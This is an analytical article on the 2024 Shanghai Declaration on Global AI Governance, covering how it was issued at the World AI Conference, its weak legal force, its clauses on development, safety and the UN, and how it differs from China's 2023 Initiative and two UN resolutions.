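# The 2024 Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance

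## How the declaration was issued and what kind of document it is

The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance is a non-binding Chinese statement about how the world should develop and regulate artificial intelligence. Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, announced it on 4 July 2024 at the opening of the city's annual World AI Conference (WAIC). The official English version, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), has just over a thousand words in five chapters, on AI development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being.

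"Global AI governance" usually means the rules, standards and institutions through which governments and others try to steer AI across borders. In mid-2024 no worldwide treaty covered it, and governments worked mostly through statements of principle. China's president, Xi Jinping, had announced one in October 2023, the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative). Two weeks later a summit in Britain produced another, the Bletchley Declaration. On 1 July 2024, three days before Chen's announcement, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-proposed resolution on AI capacity building, meaning help for countries to develop, use and regulate AI themselves.

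### The conference and its hosts

WAIC began in 2018 and is as much a trade fair as a conference. In 2020 it moved online and drew more than 250 million views, according to China Daily. The 2024 edition filled 52,000 square metres with exhibits from over 500 companies, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2024 wraps up in Shanghai with fruitful outcomes* (2024). More than 300,000 people had visited by the afternoon of 6 July, nearly double the previous year's attendance, and companies signed 24 industrial projects worth over 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion). The city also counted more than 1,300 prominent guests from over 50 countries.

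The Shanghai government does not run the event alone. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024) has a list of eight central bodies that hosted it jointly with the city:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state's economic planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator
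- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Education
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the China Association for Science and Technology

*Shanghai to host global conference on AI governance* (2024), a news item on the Shanghai Municipal Government's website, puts the number of ministries and agencies working with the city at nine, but that count probably includes the city itself.

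In 2024 the organisers lengthened the event's name to "World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance". Officials discussed the conference with the press on 20 June, 2 July and 5 July. The published accounts don't include a reason for the addition, but it fits the aims the officials described. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said beforehand that the conference was meant to advance global AI governance and to develop "an open, fair and effective governance mechanism" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024* (2024)). The day after the opening she called it an important measure for carrying out the 2023 Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 5, 2024* (2024)). Most likely, Beijing wanted its own venue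 for AI diplomacy and expanded one it already had.

The conference also gave more of its programme to safety and governance in 2024. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of that year by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that 15 of the 107 forums dealt with these subjects, up from ten of 133 a year earlier. The opening speaker was Li Qiang, China's premier and second-ranked official. Nobody of that rank had attended before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

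### The opening on 4 July 2024

The Foreign Ministry published a summary of Li's speech that evening, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). Li cited the 2023 Initiative and the UN resolution as Chinese contributions and made three suggestions to other countries.

Li's first suggestion was to deepen cooperation on innovation through joint research, cross-border data flows, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains. The request for free trade in equipment was clearly directed at the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although the ministry's summary contains no criticism of any country by name. His second suggestion addressed the gap between rich and poor. He asked countries to help developing ones build capacity and to provide cheap, easy-to-use AI services to small businesses and the public. His third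 was for governments to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards and promote an international mechanism with "universal participation", so that AI remains "safe, reliable, and controllable". "Controllable" is a standard term in Chinese AI policy that can refer to human, political or technical control, and the summary does not specify which Li meant.

Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu was blunter at the conference's main forum on governance. He opposed attempts to monopolise AI resources, dictate rules unilaterally and form exclusive alliances, according to Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024).

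About 1,000 people attended the opening. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs named three foreign guests: Luís Roberto Barroso, president of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court; Dilma Rousseff, a former Brazilian president who heads the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded; and Gerd Müller, director general of the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). None of the three had the authority to commit a national government to an AI policy.

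Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, presented the declaration. In a Chinese city the Party secretary outranks the mayor, and Chen also sits on the Politburo, which makes him one of the country's top 24 officials. According to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024), he said the declaration was committed to the "healthy, orderly and safe development of global AI" and that he looked forward to a positive response from governments, scientists and industry. Concordia AI (2024), whose representatives attended the ceremony, also said that Chen announced it.

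The same ceremony included the launch of a centre in Shanghai for AI in industry and manufacturing. UNIDO's *WAIC 2024* (2024) names the centre's partners as UNIDO, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Shanghai government. It names no partners for the declaration, which it describes only as "officially released". Müller's presence on the platform is therefore poor evidence that his organisation endorsed the text.

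Ministers from more than 30 countries also met during the conference. Concordia AI describes this roundtable as a discussion of "AI safety bottom lines", roughly the minimum limits that everyone should respect. It was the first such meeting at WAIC, and China held a second in 2025. No evidence connects the ministers to the declaration, although their meeting is a natural place to look for governments that agreed to it. Concordia AI mentions the roundtable and the declaration together, but credits the declaration to the conference. There seems to be no public official account of the 2024 roundtable, so it is unknown whether the ministers discussed the text or even saw a draft.

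### Whose declaration it is

Chinese officials and state media have differed on whose declaration it is. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs said on the day that "the conference issued" it. In *Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (Issue 52, No.2, July 2024)* (2024), the city's foreign affairs office wrote that "Shanghai released" it. Jin and Qian (2024), in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*, also treated it as the city's, and as a sign of Shanghai's commitment to developing AI under adequate controls. Xinhua, the state news agency, presented the views in the declaration as China's, and Zhu (2024), in *Call for international cooperation in growth and governance of AI*, described it as "representing China's stance on artificial intelligence".

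In one report, *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024), China Daily wrote that "the event adopted" the declaration, which suggests a collective decision. Diplomats normally use "adopt" when delegates have voted on a text, or when a chair has asked for objections and heard none. But the article describes neither step, and China Daily also reported that day that the city had "released" the declaration, so "adopted" looks like loose reporting. The official accounts include no drafter's name, list of signatories or record of a vote.

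That silence suggests that the ministers at the roundtable did not approve the text, because Chinese officials readily publicized foreign support that week. Mao Ning told reporters on 2 July that the General Assembly had adopted the capacity-building resolution by consensus and that more than 140 countries had co-sponsored it. Asked about the conference on 5 July, she claimed no such backing for the declaration and described it as "a series of proposals".

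The declaration's wording leaves it unclear who is making its commitments. Most of them begin with "we", as in "we agree", "we resolve" and "we decide", but the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English version doesn't list or define who "we" are. Some of the promises, such as the one to strengthen "regulatory and accountability mechanisms", only make sense for governments. Elsewhere "we" call upon "all countries" to act, or encourage them to write laws suited to their own conditions, which puts the speaker outside the group of states. The closing paragraph invites governments, scientists, industry and others to respond positively, an invitation Chen repeated on stage. It would be odd to ask this of governments that had already agreed.

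On this evidence, the declaration is a Chinese position paper in the form of a joint statement. The hosts issued it, and the city's leader presented it. We can only infer how much of it Beijing wrote, but a city government would be unlikely to take a position on the role of the United Nations without Beijing's clearance, and much of the text parallels Li's speech, including the phrase "AI for good". The premier also attended, and the Foreign Ministry was one of the hosts, so the content can safely be treated as national policy.

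### What force it has

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The declaration has no parties, so it is not a treaty and parliaments have nothing to ratify. It also sets no budget, deadline or reporting duty, and creates no body to check on progress.

In practice, nobody can break the declaration or withdraw from it, because no government has identifiably accepted it. For example, the declaration contains a decision to "jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, but if a government ran such a campaign, no other government could accuse it of violating the text.

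The declaration has no legal force but can still guide the people who issued it, and Shanghai is the only body that has visibly taken responsibility for carrying it out. In July 2025 the city listed implementing the declaration among its key actions on AI governance (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government*, 2025). A municipality can support research, test models and write local rules, but it cannot create the "governance mechanism of a global scope" that the declaration also advocates.

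Concordia AI raised a similar difficulty about the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a longer document that came out of WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI considered the plan's practical impact uncertain because it was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and no agencies had been publicly identified to carry it out. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to the 2024 declaration, which is shorter and less specific.

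The declaration's non-binding status does not fully explain this. The Bletchley Declaration, issued in November 2023 at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, is also non-binding and consists of broad statements about the benefits and risks of AI. But it lists the countries that agreed to it, including China and the United States. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) refers to China's part in it as a "decision to sign".

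The list of names gives Bletchley a weight that the Shanghai text lacks, because anyone can ask a listed government what it has done since and quote its own words back to it. The list is also evidence that rival governments accepted the same text, which usually takes some bargaining. Chinese officials have made use of this. On 5 July 2024, one day after Chen's announcement, the Shanghai government's deputy secretary-general, Zhuang Mudi, cited the Bletchley Declaration alongside the 2023 Initiative in a speech at Concordia AI's forum. American and British officials have no comparable reason to cite the Shanghai Declaration, since neither government endorsed it.

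## What the declaration says about development, safety, poorer countries and the UN

The verb after each "we" in the declaration shows how much the drafters were offering to do. They use "we will", "we agree to" and "we resolve" for actions they present as their own responsibility, and "we encourage" and "we call upon" for actions they ask others to take. "We recognize" and "we respect" only express a view. The table sorts the main clauses of the English version from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office into these three groups.

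| Chapter | Promises | Requests to others | Statements of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Promote research; mitigate effects on jobs; set up cooperation platforms; train AI professionals | Ensure equal rights for all countries; write national AI laws; obey the law of the customer's country | Every country has a right to independent development |
| Safety | Promote data protection rules and ethical guidelines; strengthen cybersecurity; combat disinformation and criminal use | Test AI by risk level; set up ethics review; write industry codes | Regulation should be stronger, and AI should be reviewable and traceable |
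| Governance | Share testing and certification practices; strengthen accountability | Give developing countries more say; join in governance | The UN should be the main channel |
| Public participation | Consult the public; teach people about AI | None | None |
| Well-being | Apply AI to sustainable development, healthcare, education and elderly care | Think creatively about global problems | Carrying out the declaration needs joint effort |

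The clauses on testing and ethics review, which would probably cost AI companies the most, are only requests. Many of the promises are to promote something or fight criminals, which few governments would oppose. The promise to strengthen accountability could be demanding, but the declaration gives no details.

### Development

The first chapter takes up about a third of the declaration. It opens with a promise to promote AI research in seven fields, including healthcare and ecology. Any government that funds science could claim to be doing this already. The promise to "closely watch and mitigate" the effects of AI on jobs is harder to keep, because a government would need labour statistics good enough to separate AI from other causes of job losses, and money for retraining or income support. The text contains no target and no mention of who would pay.

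The declaration also promises exchanges of "global AI research resources", without defining them. The phrase could cover datasets, computing time, published methods or the models themselves. Giving foreign researchers time on a large computing cluster costs far more than sharing a dataset. The declaration doesn't mention open-source software, an obvious way to share. By July 2026 Chinese ministries had made open source one of eight areas in a plan for international AI cooperation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

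Taken literally, "fair distribution of AI infrastructure" is the most ambitious phrase in the chapter. The Chinese verb, 分配, means to allocate or share out. *经纬度：为智能时代立心，为文明进步开路* (2026), a commentary from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), cites World Bank figures on colocation data centres, where customers rent space for their servers. High-income countries have 77% of the world's capacity and low-income countries less than 0.1%. An equal share per head would require an enormous transfer, but a share based on current demand might require almost none. The declaration does not specify which basis to use. Private companies also own much of this equipment, so governments would have to subsidise new data centres or buy computing time for poorer countries.

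The same sentence contains a promise to "avoid technical barriers". In trade law, technical barriers are product standards and tests that hinder imports. The Chinese term, 技术壁垒, can also refer to obstacles that keep a country from getting a technology, and Chinese state media understood it that way. *共同走向更加美好的智能未来* (于, 吴 and colleagues, 2024), a commentary for Xinhua, quoted the clause just after condemning unilateral sanctions and "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies. On this reading, the United States would have to lift its controls on AI chips. China would also have barriers to remove, because it has required licences to export personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020.

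The clause on data has more qualifications. It supports the "free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law", and the legal condition greatly weakens the word "free". The clause is compatible with most countries' restrictions, including China's requirement for a government security assessment before companies send certain kinds of data abroad. The law firm Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024) summarises Li Qiang's speech the same day as including the "cross-border flow of data" without the qualification. To make data move more freely in practice, governments would have to recognise each other's safeguards or agree on standard contracts.

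The Shanghai Declaration also opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", which is probably its least clear phrase. Training is the process in which a model learns patterns from data. "Discriminatory" training could mean using data that makes a model treat some groups of people worse than others. Developers would then need to test for bias and collect better data, for instance in neglected languages. But the phrase comes between a clause on data flows and one on building datasets together, so it may be about access to data. "Exclusive" training would then mean reserving data for developers from particular countries or companies. A ban on this would apply to exclusive licences between publishers and AI firms, and would also affect Chinese companies with large private stores of user data.

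The chapter is more specific about industry. The declaration calls for starting with manufacturing, logistics and mining, and for sharing related technologies and standards. It also calls for every country to have the same rights and chances in AI, under the same rules. This equality is between states, so a government could support it fully and still let an AI system discriminate among its own citizens.

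### One Chinese word for safety and security

The second chapter's English title is "Maintaining AI safety". The Chinese word behind "safety" appears to be 安全 (*anquan*). 看看新闻's *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), a report from a Shanghai news service, summarises the declaration as a call to 维护人工智能安全, which matches the English title word for word.

The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. People who write about AI in English usually separate the two. Safety concerns harm from a system that fails or behaves in ways its makers did not intend, while security concerns deliberate attacks and, more broadly, the defence of a state. A translator into English usually has to choose between them, even though a Chinese writer can leave the meaning open.

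Official translators have rendered 安全 as both "security" and "safety". The Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative, 中国外交部's *全球人工智能治理倡议*, has the phrase 发展和安全并重. The English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, has "equal emphasis on development and security". Nine months later, the declaration's translators wrote "safety". That word also appears in the English title of a Chinese framework from September 2024, which the policy database AGORA lists as *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024). TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The translators may have been following the vocabulary of the British summit at Bletchley Park, which had made "AI safety" a diplomatic term. The change in wording is poor evidence that Chinese policy had moved towards what Western researchers call AI safety.

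Later Chinese statements also use 安全 to mean both safety and security. In his speech at WAIC in July 2026, as 澎湃新闻 quotes it, Xi Jinping used the word for keeping AI under human control. In the next sentence he used it for national security, objecting to countries stretching that concept in AI. An English translation that used "safety" throughout would make little sense.

### The safety clauses

Both meanings fit the chapter, which begins with the importance of AI safety, "especially" data security and privacy. The declaration includes an agreement to promote data protection rules and to make different countries' policies interoperable, so that a company could comply with several sets of rules without rebuilding its product for each. At a WAIC forum on the day of the announcement, Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology estimated that about 33 countries and regions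 already had AI-related laws, according to 史 (2024), in *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识*, a report for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao.

The declaration then recognises a need for reliable AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced". TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) led with this phrase. To review a system, outsiders would need test results and documents about how the developer built it. Monitoring would require records of what the system does in use. Tracing a harmful output would require connecting it to a particular model version and a responsible company. All of this is feasible to some degree, but the declaration doesn't specify who would have access, so either a regulator's private inspection or a public audit would satisfy it.

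Another clause covers using AI to prevent AI risks, "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". A company might, for example, use one model to flag dangerous answers from another while a person decides what to do about them. This is the declaration's only explicit reference to human supervision, and grammatically it applies to these defensive uses and to technology for governing AI. Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, went further at the conference, saying everyone agreed that AI must always be "subject to human oversight", according to Xinhua.

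Testing by risk level means stricter checks where failure would do more harm. Shanghai already had a version of this in its 2022 regulation on the AI industry, which puts high-risk products and services on a list for special management and relies on disclosure beforehand and controls afterwards for medium and low risks, 看看新闻 reports. But the declaration sets no risk levels of its own, and countries had not agreed on any. In 环球网's *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* (2024), Yao Xu of Fudan University listed safety grades and the choice of priority risks among the unsettled questions. Two governments could therefore both follow the clause and put the same hiring tool in different risk categories.

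China also had a model for ethics review in its 2023 trial measures, under which committees examine sensitive research. The declaration encourages other countries to set up review systems "in light of their national conditions" and calls on industry to write more "timely and agile" codes for itself. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes a plan that again asks countries to act in light of their national conditions, including on "tiered" risk control.

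The remaining clauses are mostly about security in the narrow sense. The declaration pledges to prevent hacking and malware, and to combat the theft and illegal collection of personal information. It also pledges to "work together" to keep AI from terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. Police forces could do this by exchanging intelligence, and AI companies by checking who their customers are. The pledge to fight disinformation is based on respect for "international and domestic legal frameworks", so each country's law would help determine what counts as disinformation. Governments would find it easy to cooperate against a fake video used for fraud, but much harder to cooperate against a false claim about a government, because a post that one country prosecutes as a rumour may be lawful criticism in another.

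### What the safety chapter leaves out

The declaration has no clause on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The words "model" and "generative" do not appear in the English text. The declaration does not mention loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or any other catastrophic risk. It also omits military AI, although the 2023 Initiative had asked countries, especially major powers, to be prudent about it. The clause on terrorists and criminals covers only non-state groups.

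The declaration also sets no thresholds or red lines. A threshold is a measurable point at which stricter duties begin. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk. A red line is something developers must never do or allow, such as letting a system copy itself without permission.

Prominent speakers raised these subjects at the same conference, so the hosts can't have overlooked them. *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024), a Xinmin Evening News report, covers the opening day. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, described three dangers: larger versions of existing internet risks, social disruption such as unemployment, and a threat to human survival. He said scientists cared more about the first and third. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence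 Laboratory, argued that safety work lagged far behind performance work and that the two should advance at roughly the same pace. He also cited the 2023 open letter that ranked AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

于 and colleagues report that Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, warned of a conflict between "silicon-based" and carbon-based life if AI went out of control. 史 reported on a forum about frontier technology, and the article mentions both "extreme risks" and loss of control.

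The declaration probably leaves all this out because a general appeal to every country was easier to write without it. Limits on frontier models would have fallen on a handful of American and Chinese companies, and a military clause would have involved the armed forces. Broad terms such as "controllability", which appears twice, or "misuse" could still serve as a basis for such measures, and risk levels could include a top level at which systems are banned. But the declaration requires none of this, so a government that wanted any of it would have to add it.

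### Poorer countries and the UN

The English text of the declaration doesn't mention "capacity building" or the "Global South", even though the UN had adopted a resolution on AI capacity building three days earlier. The word "capacity" appears once, about technology for governing AI. Li Qiang did use the Chinese term for capacity building, 能力建设, when he spoke about developing countries at the opening, as quoted in 环球网's *推动人工智能共治共享,世界需要“中国方案”* (2024). Xinhua then reported that the declaration advocated using AI to "bolster the capabilities of developing nations", which is a generous paraphrase.

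The declaration's first chapter covers training, staff exchanges, technology transfer and fairer distribution of infrastructure, all of which could help a country build its own AI industry. The third chapter welcomes more North-South cooperation, between rich and developing countries, and South-South cooperation, among developing countries. China counts itself as a developing country, so its help to Africa or Southeast Asia falls under South-South cooperation. However, "welcome" is a weak verb, and the clause names no donor or amount.

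The declaration mentions "developing countries" only once, in a "call for" increasing their "representation and voice". The Chinese wording in 环球网 differs slightly, as it has no separate "call for" and its term for "voice", 发言权, literally means a right to speak. Representation would mean seats on the committees that write technical standards, and probably money to send experts to them, since a country can have a seat and still lack the staff to read the drafts.

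The Shanghai Declaration advocates "an AI governance mechanism of a global scope" and supports the UN as the "main channel" (主渠道). This commits China to preferring the UN, so a Chinese official who proposed moving the main work to a small group of countries would be contradicting the text. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority. China has no seat in the G7, which had been writing its own AI principles.

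The declaration commits China to little else. It contains no promise to obey UN decisions, pay for UN work or negotiate a treaty. It names no UN body to do the job and leaves open whether the global mechanism would be part of the UN. The 2025 Action Plan was more specific, supporting a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*). The word "main" also leaves room for other channels. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded WAICO, a separate intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This is consistent with the declaration as long as the UN remains the more important venue.

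### The public and its well-being

The last two chapters are short. In the fourth, the Shanghai Declaration commits to using consultations and surveys to "include the public in decision-making on AI". It doesn't specify what officials must do with the answers, so a ministry could publish a draft law, collect comments and change nothing. The rest of the chapter is about teaching people what AI is and how to use it safely.

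The fifth chapter promotes AI for sustainable development and for healthcare, education and elderly care. Xue Lan gave a reason for this at the opening, citing an analysis in which AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the UN's development goals and would hinder a smaller number (郜 and colleagues). The declaration covers only the benefits. It lists energy management as a use for AI but doesn't mention the electricity that AI consumes.

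### A chatbot under local law

The development chapter ends with the clause that has the most consequences for global rules. The Shanghai Declaration encourages each country to write AI laws based on its "national conditions". It also calls for anyone cooperating across borders to obey the laws of the country receiving the goods and services, observe applicable international law, and respect that country's social system, religious and cultural traditions, and values. The English sentence doesn't specify who must do this, but TechNode, citing the People's Daily, took it to mean companies.

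In most cases, the clause requires nothing unusual of a firm that sells a chatbot in several countries. The firm follows local privacy and consumer law, as a carmaker follows local rules on brakes, and adjusts the product where necessary. The clause also protects small countries, which might otherwise have to accept whatever a foreign company thinks is appropriate.

Suppose the global mechanism the declaration calls for produced a standard requiring chatbots to answer factual questions about elections and public officials accurately, and to tell users when they withhold an answer. If a country banned discussion of a disputed election and made it an offence even to disclose the censorship, a firm operating there could not comply with both the standard and local law. The example is hypothetical, but laws of this type exist. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require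 services to uphold "core socialist values".

The declaration has no rule for deciding which side wins. The phrase "applicable international law" doesn't settle it, because a treaty applies only to states that have accepted it and a voluntary standard isn't law. Respect for "values" makes the firm's position harder, because a company can look up a statute but has to guess at a country's values or ask the government, whose answer may differ from what many citizens believe.

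Privacy law can cause the same conflict, even without censorship. The safety chapter calls for AI that can be traced, and tracing a harmful answer may require the firm to keep records of conversations. A host country with strict privacy law might order the firm to delete them within days. Negotiators could solve this with a limited exception for serious incidents, but the host country would have to agree to change its rules. The declaration gives it a respectable reason to refuse.

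How serious the problem is depends on what a shared standard covers. Governments disagree deeply about politics, religion and privacy, so a standard on those subjects would constantly conflict with local law. But hardly any government wants a chatbot to help strangers make a biological weapon, so a standard limited to dangers like that could coexist with almost any country's laws and values. The declaration's approach to sovereignty would leave the most room for common rules on catastrophic risks, which the declaration does not mention.

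## How it differs from China's 2023 initiative and the 2024 UN resolution

Much of the declaration's wording comes from China's 2023 initiative. The declaration has far less in common with the 2024 UN resolution on capacity-building, although China proposed that too.

### The 2023 Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The announcement came two weeks before the British AI summit at Bletchley Park, and Huang argued in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* that it helped China set the tone. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023), China's UN ambassador, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the English text. It became a General Assembly document on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley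 summit opened.

The Initiative has a short introduction and eleven proposals. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) groups the Initiative's contents under development, security and governance. The declaration's first three chapters cover the same subjects in the same order.

China also used the Initiative to complain about American policy. One proposal opposes "forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI and using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called this a "thinly veiled broadside" at the United States. Huang traces the complaint to a Chinese position paper on AI ethics from November 2022, which denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology and advocated regulation suited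 to "national conditions". The Initiative was more explicit about national sovereignty and, as Huang notes, made it a separate principle.

### The American and Chinese resolutions at the UN

The United States proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024 as resolution 78/265, and China was one of its 123 co-sponsors. The resolution covers only civilian AI. It asks governments to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and encourages them to test AI before deployment and study its effects on jobs.

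The UN General Assembly then adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311), on 1 July 2024. Fu Cong, China's ambassador at the time, told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary and that the American one was "more general", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

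The Chinese resolution also reuses American wording. Both texts open with a commitment to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries", and they define trustworthy AI in nearly the same way. UN diplomats often recycle agreed language to avoid renegotiating it. China held four rounds of consultations with other members, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024).

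Resolution 78/311 has 15 operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that contain its decisions and requests. The main ones are:

- Paragraph 2 encourages governments to include AI in their national development plans, and asks for more money and technical help for developing countries.
- Paragraph 5 lists forms of help, such as staff training, joint research laboratories and centres for AI capacity building.
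- Paragraph 6 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".
- Paragraph 7 covers open-source AI, training data in more languages, and measures against algorithmic bias.
- Paragraph 9 asks UN agencies to research the subject and give countries tailored assistance.
- Paragraph 15 asks the Secretary-General to report on developing countries' difficulties at the Assembly's eightieth session, which began in September 2025.

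The resolution limits its commitments mostly through qualifying phrases. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that owns a technology can refuse or set its own price. The joint laboratories are voluntary. UN agencies have to act within their existing mandates and resources, and the Secretary-General gets no extra money for the report. The resolution is non-binding, sets no funding target and excludes military AI.

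### What the declaration kept from the Initiative

Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (2024) that the declaration "was developed to extend and implement" the Initiative's principles. The Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning and People's Daily (2024), the Communist Party's newspaper, instead credited the conference with carrying out the Initiative. A conference can promote a policy in many ways, so these statements don't show that the declaration itself implements any of it.

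The declaration never mentions the Initiative but clearly draws on it. Both documents call for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored and traced". Both promise "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules" for all countries, and both name terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups in the same order. Their clauses on stolen personal data and on using AI to prevent AI risks are also nearly identical.

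The differences are larger on the subjects where governments disagree:

| Subject | 2023 Initiative | Declaration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Developers should ensure AI "always remains under human control" | Human supervision when using AI against AI risks; "controllability" as a general aim | Softened |
| Military AI | Countries, especially major ones, should be "prudent and responsible" | Nothing | Dropped |
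| Exclusive groups | Opposes them | Nothing explicit; equal treatment for all countries | Dropped |
| Unilateral sanctions | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | "Avoid technical barriers" | Softened |
| Sovereignty | Respect it and "strictly abide by" local law | Obey local law; respect social systems, religion, culture and values | Word dropped, content widened |
| Testing by risk level | Promote a testing system | Encourage countries to set one up "in light of their national conditions" | Kept, but left to each country |
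| New institution | Supports UN discussions on creating one | A global "mechanism", with the UN as "main channel" | Replaced |

The Initiative made "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI, responsible for keeping it under human control. It also called on them to make their systems easier to explain and predict. The declaration contains neither request. It supports controllable AI in general terms but includes very little about what developers have to do.

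The declaration's treatment of sovereignty is harder to classify. It omits the word "sovereignty" and the Initiative's objection to using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The Initiative's Chinese text is stricter than its English version. It objects to exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology to manipulate public opinion, which suggests that the target was a technologically stronger state. It also requires foreign suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of local courts and regulators, a demand missing from the English. The declaration only pledges to combat manipulation and disinformation jointly. Yet it gives governments more room to set their own rules than the Initiative did, because it brings back the phrase "national conditions" and adds religion, culture and values to what foreigners must respect.

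The change from "institution" to "mechanism" also appears in Chinese. The Initiative uses 机构 (an institution or organisation), while the declaration, as quoted by 环球网, uses 机制 (a mechanism). An institution would normally have staff, a budget and an address, while regular meetings between governments could count as a mechanism. But the declaration made a stronger commitment to the mechanism than China had made to the institution. In 2023 China only supported "discussions" about an institution, whereas the 2024 declaration advocated "establishing" a mechanism. The Initiative's introduction had also used "mechanism", as did Li Qiang in his speech at the opening. The declaration therefore dropped a specific proposal, but calling this a retreat from global governance would be an exaggeration.

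Three smaller omissions affect developing countries and ordinary users. The declaration leaves out the Initiative's support for making AI available on open-source terms. It calls for North-South cooperation and fairer infrastructure, where the Initiative favoured "assistance" to developing countries. It also opposes "discriminatory" data training but, unlike the Initiative, does not specify bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.

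### What the drafters added

The declaration's additions to the Initiative are mostly practical. It covers jobs, the flow of data between countries, healthcare, education, care for the elderly, and particular industries such as logistics and mining, none of which the Initiative mentions. It also covers making different countries' data rules compatible. The Initiative welcomes individuals' participation in governance, but the declaration goes further by proposing public consultations and surveys.

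Some of these subjects had become common in diplomacy since October 2023. The American resolution that China co-sponsored in March 2024 includes jobs, public awareness of AI and "trusted cross-border data flows". Li's speech also covered employment and data. Hardly any of the wording matches, so the declaration may have taken the subjects from either source or from the general debate.

Cai is therefore right that the declaration extends the Initiative, at least in the number of subjects it covers. The claim that it also "implements" the Initiative is much harder to defend. To implement the clause on testing, for instance, someone would have to define risk levels, choose tests and find a body to run them. The closest the declaration comes is an agreement to share testing and certification practices with international organisations, but it doesn't name any or set a date. It also leaves out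 two of the Initiative's more concrete positions, on military AI and a new institution. Cai's description of the declaration as "proposing concrete strategies" for cooperation overstates how specific it is.

### More detail and more support at the UN

*China's ambitions for global AI governance* (Roberts, 2024) calls all three texts vague. This is fair to the declaration and the Initiative but a little harsh on the resolution, whose paragraphs name the governments, UN agencies or development banks that should act. The resolution also requests a report, which gives later readers something to check. An official in a poor country could use paragraph 5 to ask a richer government for a training course or a joint laboratory. The declaration's promise to cultivate "more AI professionals" would be less useful to them because it doesn't identify who made it.

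The declaration is more specific than Resolution 78/311 on regulation and crime, though its clauses are brief. The resolution says AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, but it has no testing scheme, no clause on hacking and nothing about terrorists.

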